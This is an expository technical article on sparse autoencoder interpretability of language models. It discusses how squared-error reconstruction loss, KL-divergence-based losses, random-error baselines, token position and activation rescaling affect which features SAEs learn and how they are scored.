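# Reconstruction loss and token position in sparse autoencoder interpretability

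## How a sparse autoencoder is trained, scored and interpreted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few items from a long list. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models. They call the items features, or latents, and hope that a person can tell what each one stands for, such as text in Arabic script or the national debt. The standard method comes largely from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which trained SAEs on a one-layer language model.

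Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which SAEs did no better than simple baselines at detecting or steering concepts that the researcher had named in advance. They argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody had specified. If they are right, the features an SAE learns and how they are named matter a great deal, because the researcher has no known correct answers to check them against.

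### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, called the residual stream, and updates that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns that vector into a probability for every possible next token.

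An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 activations at each layer. In GPT-2 small, each residual stream activation is a vector of 768 numbers. Each activation can contain information about the text before it as well as the current token.

The individual numbers often don't correspond to any concept a person could name. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. Under this hypothesis, the directions overlap but interfere little because only a few concepts are present at any one token. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

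### From activation to reconstruction

The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and computes $M$ feature strengths, where $M$ is usually much larger than $n$. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, $n$ was 512 and $M$ was 4,096.

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

Here $W_{enc}$ is a matrix of learned weights, the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the active features, each in proportion to its strength:

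$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared error, and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Without some pressure toward sparsity, the SAE could use every feature at every token, and with more features than dimensions it could copy the activation without separating its components.

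Researchers want few active features, but a count has no gradient to train on, so the L1 penalty penalizes total strength instead. The main side effect is shrinkage, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) illustrate with a single feature in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose the right strength is 1 and $\lambda = 1$. The loss at strength $f$ is then $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1/2$. Training therefore halves the feature's strength, even though $f = 1$ would give a perfect reconstruction. The penalty would also fall if training shrank all the strengths and lengthened the decoder directions to compensate, so the recipe keeps every direction at length one.

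Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the penalty by using an older rule, TopK. It keeps the $k$ largest strengths at each token and sets the rest to zero, so the training loss is the squared error plus, in practice, a small extra term to revive features that have stopped firing. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) applied to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, zeroes any strength below a learned threshold and penalises the number of features left. These rules limit features in different ways, but all of them measure reconstruction by squared error, which depends on the size of a mistake regardless of how the missing part would have affected later layers.

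### Stored and shuffled activations

Training an SAE requires a great many activations. Bricken and colleagues ran their model over 40 million passages, sampled the activations of 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them so that every batch of 8,192 mixed many passages. Activations from the same passage tend to be similar, so a batch drawn from only one would bias the weights towards its subject. They also list sampling too many tokens per passage as one likely cause of dead features, which never become active.

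Researchers store activations mainly because storage costs much less than running the model again. For *Gemma Scope*, a Google DeepMind release of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. Having the activations on disk also let them retrain with other sparsity settings whenever they wanted. They shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million and guessed, without testing this systematically, that a perfect shuffle would not help much.

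This arrangement favours squared error, because researchers can compute it from the stored vector and its reconstruction alone, without running the language model. A loss that depends on the model's output requires running the later layers with the rest of the text in place. Shuffling also separates each vector from its neighbours and discards its position in the text, so training treats an activation from position 3 the same way as one from position 900.

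### The scores

The first score is L0, the average number of features active per token. The others measure what the reconstructions lose at a given L0.

Squared error, or MSE, is the average of $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ over tokens. Some teams also divide by the number of dimensions, so raw values from different papers may not be comparable. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes the scale by comparing the SAE with a dummy that always outputs the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

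$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

FVU is 0 for a perfect SAE, 1 for an SAE no better than the dummy, and above 1 for a worse one. Many papers instead report variance explained, which is 1 minus FVU, and the formulas differ slightly. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in each dimension, taken over all scored tokens. That version is a little more lenient because a constant offset in the error doesn't add to its variance.

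To see what the errors do to the model, researchers put the reconstructions in place of the activations and let the model finish its computation. The model's loss, or cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss increase is the rise in that number. The KL divergence compares the whole next-token distribution $p$ of the untouched model with the distribution $q$ after the change:

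$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v) \log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The two can come apart. A reconstruction may raise the probability of the right token in one place and lower it in another, and in the average loss these changes cancel. KL divergence is never negative at any token, so it has no such cancellation.

A loss increase of 0.4 is hard to judge on its own, and many papers convert it into a percentage called loss recovered:

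$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H}$$

$H$ is the model's original loss, $H^*$ is its loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when the activations are set to zero. If $H = 3.1$, $H^* = 3.5$ and $H_0 = 12$, the loss recovered is $(12 - 3.5)/(12 - 3.1) = 8.5/8.9$, or about 95.5%.

That score makes the SAE look better than it is. A loss increase of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before (in the geometric mean). A far worse SAE that raised the loss to 4.0 would still score 90%. Scores are this high because the baseline loss of 12 comes from zeroing the residual stream, which carries each layer's results to all later layers. Zeroing it removes nearly everything the model has computed so far. Gao and colleagues objected to the measure because even a poor reconstruction scores well against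 such a damaging baseline. Their own largest SAE, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions had the loss expected of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Bricken and colleagues had already warned that removing the MLP from their small model might be an especially bad baseline, and they treated their own percentage as an overestimate. The measure is still used in the benchmark suite *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), *Aligned Training* (2026) and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), the last of which also reports the loss increase. It is safe for comparing SAEs at the same layer of the same model on the same text, because $H$ and $H_0$ are then fixed and the percentage is just the loss increase on another scale. It can mislead badly when used to compare SAEs across layers or models. Lieberum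 and colleagues used the loss increase itself as their main score.

### How features get names, and how researchers test them

An SAE can score well on sparsity and reconstruction without learning useful features, so someone also has to examine the features. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could keep a separate direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with one feature per token, but the features would be uninteresting. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

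The simplest way to interpret a feature is to run a large body of text through the model and read the passages where the feature is strongest. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that was active mostly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% where the feature was strong and only 25% where it was barely active. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second approach, in which researchers compare a feature's decoder direction with the model's output vocabulary and list the words it points towards.

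A sparse autoencoder can have thousands or millions of features, so a language model has to do most of the interpreting. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude 2 a set of 49 examples for each feature: ten of the strongest activations, two from each of twelve lower bands of strength, five random examples, and ten in which the tokens that most activate the feature appeared in other contexts. Claude wrote a short explanation of the feature, then used it in a fresh session to predict the feature's activation strength on 60 further examples. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. *SAEBench* uses a simpler method, in which a language model predicts which sequences activate the feature and the score is its accuracy.

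An explanation of this kind covers when a feature is active. It leaves open whether the model makes any use of it, since an SAE could pick up a regularity in the text that plays no part in the model's computation. The standard check is ablation. The researcher subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation $h_t$ at token $t$,

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - f_i\, d_i$$

lets the model finish, and compares its predictions with the original ones. If a feature is active on the second token of a three-token text, the effect shows in the prediction of the third. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature in a short Arabic passage, the model got worse at predicting every Arabic token and better at predicting the full stop. Training never used these effects, so they count as independent evidence for the feature.

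Researchers differ in where they ablate a feature and where they measure the effect. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the feature at every token. Gao and colleagues ablated at one token and measured the changes in the output over 16 tokens, starting with that one. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, measures the KL divergence at the ablated token and also one and three tokens later.

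### Four places where position enters

Token position first matters in the choice of training tokens. Gao and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens, so their training data contained no activations from later positions. Lieberum and colleagues excluded beginning-of-sequence (BOS), end-of-sequence and padding tokens.

The tokens used for scoring are a separate choice. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows *SAEBench* in excluding special tokens, and computes its core scores on 128-token sequences. *Gemma Scope* used sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each score is an average over tokens, so a few positions with extremely large activations, especially the first token, can dominate it.

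To run an ablation, researchers also need a token position at which to measure its effect. A feature may be active at hundreds of tokens, and according to Noël, the convention is to measure where it is strongest. Because the SAE computes these strengths, using a different SAE can move the measurement to a different token without the researcher choosing to move it.

Finally, someone picks the tokens that a person or a language model will use to name the feature. These are also often the tokens where the feature activates most strongly, so naming is easy to confuse with measuring. Noël distinguishes the two by the errors they can cause, since poorly chosen examples lead to a wrong description of the feature and measuring at the wrong position gives a wrong number.

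These defaults leave open how squared error affects the reconstructions and the features, compared with losses that take the model's computation into account. They also leave open how much of what researchers report about features depends on which tokens they used to train, score, measure and name them.

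## What squared error rewards and when it departs from what the model uses

Squared error is a useful target for training an SAE as long as larger reconstruction errors also change the model's predictions more. This can fail because squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, while the model's later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others.

### Squared error is a sum over directions

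Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error at one token, and let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be any set of perpendicular directions of length one. By Pythagoras's theorem,

$$\|e\|^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (u_j^\top e)^2$$

The principal components are a convenient choice of directions. PC1 is the direction along which activations vary most, PC2 is the perpendicular direction along which they vary most after that, and so on. If the variance along $u_j$ is $\sigma_j^2$, and $r_j$ is the average squared error along $u_j$ as a fraction of that variance, then

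$$\text{MSE} = \sum_j r_j\,\sigma_j^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_j r_j\,\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Lowering $r_j$ by one percentage point reduces the squared error by 1 if the variance along that direction is 100, and by 0.01 if the variance is 1. Since an SAE can use only a few features at each token, training on this loss favours features that cover the high-variance directions.

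The variance of a language model's activations is spread very unevenly across directions, and a few tokens with extreme activations can account for much of the imbalance. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that two of GPT-2's 768 directions held 90% of the variance after block 3. Salfati then kept only the top principal components in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the model's loss. With eight directions, which hold about 95% of the variance, perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441, a loss increase of about 4.3. With 256 directions and about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145, a loss increase of about 1.1, even though an SAE that left the same share of variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.001) would look nearly perfect.

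The experiment used a projection, not an SAE, and errors from several blocks may have compounded. Still, it shows that a small share of the variance can contain much of what the model uses. In Salfati's explanation, a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by its sensitivity, which is how strongly the output responds to a change along it. Squared error accounts only for the variance.

### From an error to a change in the predictions

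The sensitivity has an exact definition for small errors. Let $z$ be the vector after the model's last layer. The model gives each vocabulary token $v$ a probability $p(v)$ proportional to $\exp(w_v^\top z)$, where $w_v$ is the output vector for that token. Suppose an error earlier in the model shifts $z$ by $\Delta$. Putting both distributions into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$D_{KL} = A(z+\Delta) - A(z) - \bar{w}^\top \Delta, \qquad A(z) = \log \sum_v \exp(w_v^\top z)$$

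where $\bar{w}$ is the average output vector, weighted by $p$. This average is also the gradient of $A$. The last two terms therefore cancel the constant and linear parts of the Taylor expansion of $A(z+\Delta)$, and the expansion starts with the quadratic part:

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta, \qquad F = \sum_v p(v)\,(w_v - \bar{w})(w_v - \bar{w})^\top$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information of the output. It is large for directions that move probability between already plausible tokens, and zero for a direction that raises every token's score equally, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

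The layers after the SAE turn the error $e$ into the shift $\Delta$. For a small error this step is approximately linear, so $\Delta \approx -Je$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $z$ with respect to $x$. Substituting this gives

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top G e, \qquad G = J^\top F J$$

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *FishBack* for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by pushing its activations in a chosen direction. They call $G$ the pullback Fisher metric because it carries the Fisher information at the output back to an earlier layer. The sensitivity of a direction $u$ is $u^\top G u$. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) notes that the construction is standard and that replacing the Fisher information with the identity matrix gives a simpler case. Here, that case would mean measuring squared error after the last layer.

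Squared error at the SAE's own layer amounts to a stronger assumption, that $G = cI$ for some constant $c$. All directions then have the same sensitivity, and the KL divergence is just $\tfrac{c}{2}\|e\|^2$. Wang and colleagues prove how well the best choice of $c$ can do:

$$\min_c \frac{\|G - cI\|_F}{\|G\|_F} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{R}{n}}, \qquad R = \frac{\left(\sum_i g_i\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

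Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the $g_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G$, which are its sensitivities along its own principal directions. $R$ is roughly the number of directions that share the sensitivity. If all $n$ are equally sensitive, $R = n$ and the mismatch is zero. In GPT-2 small, with $G$ computed exactly in 100 contexts at each of four layers, $R$ was between about 6 and 34 out of 768, and the mismatch was between 97.8% and 99.6%. The assumption fitted worst at layer 3, the earliest measured.

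Squared error also depends on the units of the activations. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that a model can compute the same predictions from differently scaled activations. Doubling all activations along one direction and adjusting the later weights to compensate would leave the predictions unchanged, but the same relative error along that direction would count four times as much in the squared error. In the quadratic formula, the sensitivity would fall to a quarter, which would cancel this increase.

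The formula is accurate for small changes. Picozzi compared predicted and measured KL divergence in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio between the two had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

SAE errors can be much larger than this. Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the quadratic formula is guaranteed to be accurate, and the typical steering step in their synthetic models was 82 to 1,183 times that radius. So for SAE errors, the formula is better for comparing directions than for calculating the exact KL divergence.

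Picozzi also tested the formula on 303 ablations of single SAE features in Pythia-410M, a kind of change that SAE researchers often make. The formula's ranking of the effects had a correlation of 0.997 with the true ranking, compared with 0.896 for ranking the ablations by how strongly the feature was active. If all decoder directions have the same length, ranking by activation is the same as ranking by the squared size of the change, so size alone was already a good guide in this test.

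### An example with two directions

Suppose activations vary along only two directions, $u$ and $v$. The variances are 100 and 1, and the sensitivities are 0.01 and 1. Two SAEs leave the following average errors:

| | Squared error on $u$ | Squared error on $v$ | Total squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.505 |
| SAE B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.015 |

The KL divergence is $\tfrac12(0.01 \times 1 + 1 \times 1) = 0.505$ for A and $\tfrac12(0.01 \times 3) = 0.015$ for B, so A changes the model's predictions about 34 times as much as B does. Yet A has the lower squared error, with an FVU of 2.0% against 3.0%. A's error along $v$ equals the whole variance along $v$, so its reconstruction may contain no information about that direction.

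The two directions are equally important by Salfati's measure, since variance times sensitivity is 1 for both. Leaving out either one would produce a KL divergence of 0.5. But leaving out $u$ increases squared error by 100, while leaving out $v$ increases it by only 1.

The example depends on unequal sensitivities, and the evidence on this conflicts. Salfati added small amounts of noise along each of GPT-2's 768 principal components and found that the sensitivity, averaged over tokens, was approximately uniform across them. Wang and colleagues measured $G$ in one context at a time. Both results can hold if the sensitive directions differ between contexts, since the average could then be much flatter than any single $G$.

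If the average were flat and the errors had no relation to the sensitive directions at each token, the average KL divergence would be proportional to the average squared error, making squared error a good proxy. But an SAE's error depends on the same activation that determines $G$, so it could fall on the sensitive directions more or less often than chance. Experiments that compare SAE errors with random ones test whether it does.

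### Errors that affect later tokens

So far the formula has covered one token and the prediction made there. Attention also lets later tokens read the reconstruction. If $J_{st}$ describes how an activation at token $t$ affects the final vector at token $s$, and $F_s$ is the Fisher information there, the total KL divergence over a text is approximately

$$\frac12 \sum_s \Big(\sum_{t \le s} J_{st}\, e_t\Big)^{\!\top} F_s \Big(\sum_{t \le s} J_{st}\, e_t\Big)$$

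Squared error adds up $\|e_t\|^2$ for each token separately, so it misses two things in this expression. First, an error that doesn't harm the next prediction may do a lot of harm to a later one. If a text introduces a character's name at token 5, the details of that activation may hardly matter for token 6 but decide the prediction at token 50. Second, errors at different tokens interact, because their effects add up inside the brackets before squaring. Several small errors in the same direction can reinforce each other, and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

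### The argument that squared error finds the wrong features

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue that squared error also leads to the wrong features, which would be a more serious problem than poor reconstruction alone. They call a feature functionally important if it helps explain the network's behaviour on its training distribution.

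The argument starts from the premise that an SAE has a fixed number of features and can use only a few at a time, so its training loss determines which ones it learns. Limited capacity is hard to dispute for large models, because GPT-4's language-modeling loss rose substantially even when its activations were replaced with reconstructions from Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature SAE.

Braun and colleagues doubt that a larger SAE would solve this, because of feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had observed that a larger SAE may split one feature into several that each cover a smaller part of the data. Splitting can continue until every activation has its own feature, so the extra capacity can go to finer details instead of missing features.

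The remaining premise is that a feature's effect on squared error may not correlate strongly with its functional importance. The measurements of $G$ support this for directions in general. Braun and colleagues also found that an SAE trained on squared error faithfully represented one direction in GPT-2 small that had low functional importance. If all three premises hold, an SAE can use much of its capacity on features the model hardly needs. To avoid this, Braun and colleagues train on the KL divergence at the model's output instead.

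They also concede the main objection to their argument. If the activations were built from a small, finite set of true features, an SAE could learn all of them by minimising squared error, including the functionally important ones, so it would not have to choose between features that explain the most variance and features the model is most sensitive to.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20 so that the SAEs had enough capacity.

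In the easier version, all true features were equally frequent, and a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs were JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch instead of each token) and Matryoshka (which arranges its features in a hierarchy). They explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

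So the reply can be right, but a finite set of features and enough capacity do not guarantee that it is. The results also don't show that the failures came from a gap between how much variance a feature explains and how much a model uses it, because no later layers used these artificial activations. All four designs minimise squared error, and one succeeded in the easier case. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's stricter limit on active features.

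One reason that good reconstructions can come from wrong features is that the feature directions overlap. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates the resulting term in the loss. In simplified form, let $D$ be the matrix of true directions and $\delta$ the mistakes in their strengths. The squared error of the activation is then

$$\|D\delta\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + \delta^\top (D^\top D - I)\,\delta$$

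The last term can be negative, and when it is, the errors partly cancel. Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the SAE overestimates the strength of one by 1 and underestimates the strength of the other by 1. The squared error is 2 in the strengths but only 0.2 in the activation.

Having too few SAE features causes a different problem when the true features are correlated. *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines an SAE with one feature and data with two true features, where the second occurs only together with the first. The loss is lowest when the SAE's direction lies between the first feature and the sum of both, so the SAE learns a mixture. Squaring encourages this because it penalizes one large error more than two errors half the size. An error of 1/2 on each of two features gives a loss of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, while getting one exactly right and missing the other gives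 a loss of 1. In these experiments, SAEs with enough features recovered the true ones despite the correlation.

A loss based on KL divergence would account for how sensitive the model's output is to each error, but it would not automatically fix the bias towards frequent features or hedging. In Korznikov and colleagues' realistic data, the most frequent features could be about 20,000 times as common as the rarest, and their contribution to the squared error was larger by about the same factor. An average KL divergence would also count a rare feature only at the few tokens where it occurs. Its quadratic approximation also squares the error, so two half-errors can still give a lower loss than one whole error.

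### Squared error and KL divergence often fall together

The strongest evidence for squared error comes from Gao and colleagues. They kept L0 fixed, varied only the number of features, and found a clean power law between squared error and both KL divergence and the increase in loss. Among these SAEs, lower squared error reliably meant predictions closer to the original model's.

The quadratic formula explains why this can happen even if $G$ is far from a multiple of the identity. If a larger SAE shrinks the errors by the same factor in every direction, $\|e\|^2$ and $e^\top G e$ fall in proportion. If the relative sizes of the errors in different directions also change steadily with the number of features, the result could be a power law with a different exponent.

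The relationship is weaker when something other than the number of features changes. In GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 128, Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs increased the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions did at the same squared error. The power law also no longer held when they changed the number of active features after training. SAEs A and B in the two-direction example differ in this way because their errors have different shapes.

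The law therefore supports using squared error to choose among SAEs that share a training method and an L0. It provides little evidence about whether another loss would have led to better features, because all the SAEs on the curve were trained with the same loss.

Good reconstructions may also be a poor guide to what individual features do. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same site in Gemma-3 1B and tested how well the combined effects of several features explained the model's behaviour on three tasks, including simple copying and subject–verb agreement. FVU was nearly useless for identifying where the combined effects would be hard to predict. Across 1,800 cases per task, its correlation with two kinds of prediction error was between −0.11 and 0.03, while a measure built from the feature effects themselves had correlations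 of 0.20 to 0.43.

### Random errors of the same size

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions and measured the change in the model's predictions. He then replaced the same activations with random points at the same distance from the originals, so that both replacements had the same squared error. In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions raised KL divergence and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer.

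When errors are small, a random error of length $\epsilon$ causes an average KL divergence of $\tfrac12 \epsilon^2\,\text{tr}(G)/n$, where $\text{tr}(G)/n$ is the average sensitivity over all directions. A ratio of 3 would then mean that the SAE's errors lie along directions three times as sensitive as average.

Gurnee changed the activation at only one token to check whether the SAE's errors at different tokens were reinforcing each other, which independent random errors would not do. He still found a gap of more than 2 at that token. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random error, but others did far more.

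The main objection is that Gurnee's random errors don't make a fair comparison. They were isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an isotropic error mostly points in directions where activations hardly vary.

Earlier in 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel had tried a more realistic baseline, moving an activation towards a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that moving towards another vector also subtracts part of the original activation, which has a large effect of its own. They therefore used the difference between two such random vectors as the direction of the error, and in another version, the difference between two real activations.

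With these baselines, most of the gap closed. At layer 6, SAE errors and the covariance-matched random errors produced nearly the same KL divergence. Results varied considerably between layers, which Lee and Heimersheim left as an open question. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) later summarised these replies by writing that the effect disappears, a stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim made.

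Their result removes most of the reason to think that SAE errors are peculiar, but it does not show that squared error is the right loss. Covariance-matched errors had a larger effect than isotropic errors of the same length, which is direct evidence that equal squared errors can change the model's predictions by different amounts. End-to-end SAEs are another example, since they have a high squared error but a low KL divergence.

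This also fits poorly with Salfati's finding of uniform sensitivity, which implies that both kinds of random error should have had about the same effect. The size of the changes may explain the difference. Salfati used noise of about 1% of an activation's length, while Lee and Heimersheim used changes of up to length 101, more than the average distance between two activations (about 82). As they increased the length of the change, KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly, not quadratically as in the formula for small errors.

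There may be no fully neutral random baseline. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features and matched some of their statistical and geometric properties to those of real activations. Real activations are surrounded by a plateau, a region where small changes hardly affect the output, but the artificial ones lacked it. So the model's response to an error depends on structure that matching the covariance does not reproduce.

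### What the remaining error contains

Engels and colleagues tested whether SAE errors can be predicted from the original activation, which would be difficult if the errors were random noise. They fitted linear functions from the activation to the error, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used only tokens after position 200 because earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct.

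Such a linear function explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation. Pure shrinkage would give a value near 1, so the function was doing more than undoing shrinkage. Larger and smaller SAEs had the largest errors on the same tokens.

Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Looking at squared error by direction suggests one way this could happen. If an SAE ignores a low-variance direction, as A may do with $v$ in the example, its error along that direction is the activation's own component there, which a linear function of the activation can predict perfectly. Engels and colleagues did not test whether those subspaces had low variance, so this remains a possible explanation.

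The rest of the error, which no linear function of the activation predicts, instead stayed roughly constant at middle layers as the number of features grew with L0 fixed. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part had an FVU of about 0.59, against 0.54 for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn.

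Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size when left in the reconstruction. This is a point in favour of squared error, although the model can be much more sensitive to some individual directions than to others.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons why an SAE may fall short. One is that squared error does not match the pullback Fisher metric. The other is that activations may lie on a curved surface, which a sum of a few straight feature directions can only approximate. The paper does not compute the Fisher metric, so its experiments provide evidence only about the shape of the surface.

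They analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they estimated the curvature of the activations and their intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally. In both models, these two properties predicted how quickly squared error fell as SAEs grew, including at layers left out of the fit, and predicted it better than layer depth alone. In 150 artificial datasets where curvature and intrinsic dimension could vary independently, intrinsic dimension governed how fast error fell as SAEs grew, and curvature governed the error left at the largest size.

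Weighting the loss by $G$ would not remove this second obstacle. It would change which errors count most, but the SAE would still have to approximate a curved surface with a few straight directions.

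## Squared error on rescaled activations

Rescaling the stored activations before computing squared error changes which errors count most. Each choice of scale amounts to a different guess about the sensitivities in $G$.

### One constant for the whole dataset

The mildest version multiplies every activation by the same number $s$. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues chose $s$ so that the average squared length was 1. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, made the average length $\sqrt{n}$ instead:

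$$x \leftarrow s\,x, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}} \quad\text{or}\quad s = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|}$$

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues kept the first convention for Gemma 3 in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), and Anthropic's researchers describe the second in their Transformer Circuits Thread.

A single constant makes training indifferent to the overall size of the activations. It multiplies every squared error by $s^2$, so FVU and the relative weight of each direction stay the same. What changes is the balance between the squared error and any sparsity penalty. With decoder directions of length one, the feature strengths also grow by a factor of $s$, and the loss with an L1 penalty becomes

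$$s^2\|e\|^2 + \lambda s \sum_i f_i = s^2\Big(\|e\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\sum_i f_i\Big)$$

If one layer's activations are ten times as long as another's, the same $\lambda$ is effectively a tenth as strong there, or a hundredth as strong if it penalizes the number of active features, as in JumpReLU. Lieberum and colleagues report that raw lengths vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so without the constant they would have had to tune $\lambda$ separately for each one. After training, they folded $s$ into the SAE's weights so users can feed in raw activations.

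The choice of scaling constant matters more when one SAE covers several layers, because a squared error summed over layers depends mostly on the layers with the largest activation norms. McDougall and colleagues therefore scale each layer separately in their multi-layer models, which gives the layers similar weight.

Many researchers also subtract the average activation $\mu$ from every activation. This doesn't change the lowest achievable squared error, because the decoder's offset can learn $\mu$, but it can greatly affect training. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) shows that if $\mu$ is much larger than the variation around it, features pointing away from $\mu$ start out with negative inputs on every token and never fire. On the protein model AlphaFold3, subtracting $\mu$ cut the share of dead features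 at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. For all the language models in the comparison, autoencoders could be fitted without dead features.

### A separate scale for each token

Gao and colleagues rescaled each activation by its own statistics. They subtracted the average $m(x)$ of the activation's own $n$ numbers, which is different from subtracting the average activation $\mu$, and then divided by the length of the result:

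$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - m(x)\mathbf{1}}{\|x - m(x)\mathbf{1}\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains one SAE on activations from many layers, divides by the standard deviation of the $n$ numbers instead, which is the same operation up to a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. In both versions, the loss from an error of a given size on the original scale is inversely proportional to the squared length of the centred activation. If one token's centred activation is 100 times as long as another's, the same absolute error adds 1/10,000 as much to the loss.

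The training loss then doesn't depend on the original length or coordinate average of each token's activation vector, so the SAE never has to reconstruct them. To return a reconstruction to the original scale, researchers have to save both numbers for each token and reapply them. They can't fold the numbers into the SAE's weights because the numbers differ between tokens.

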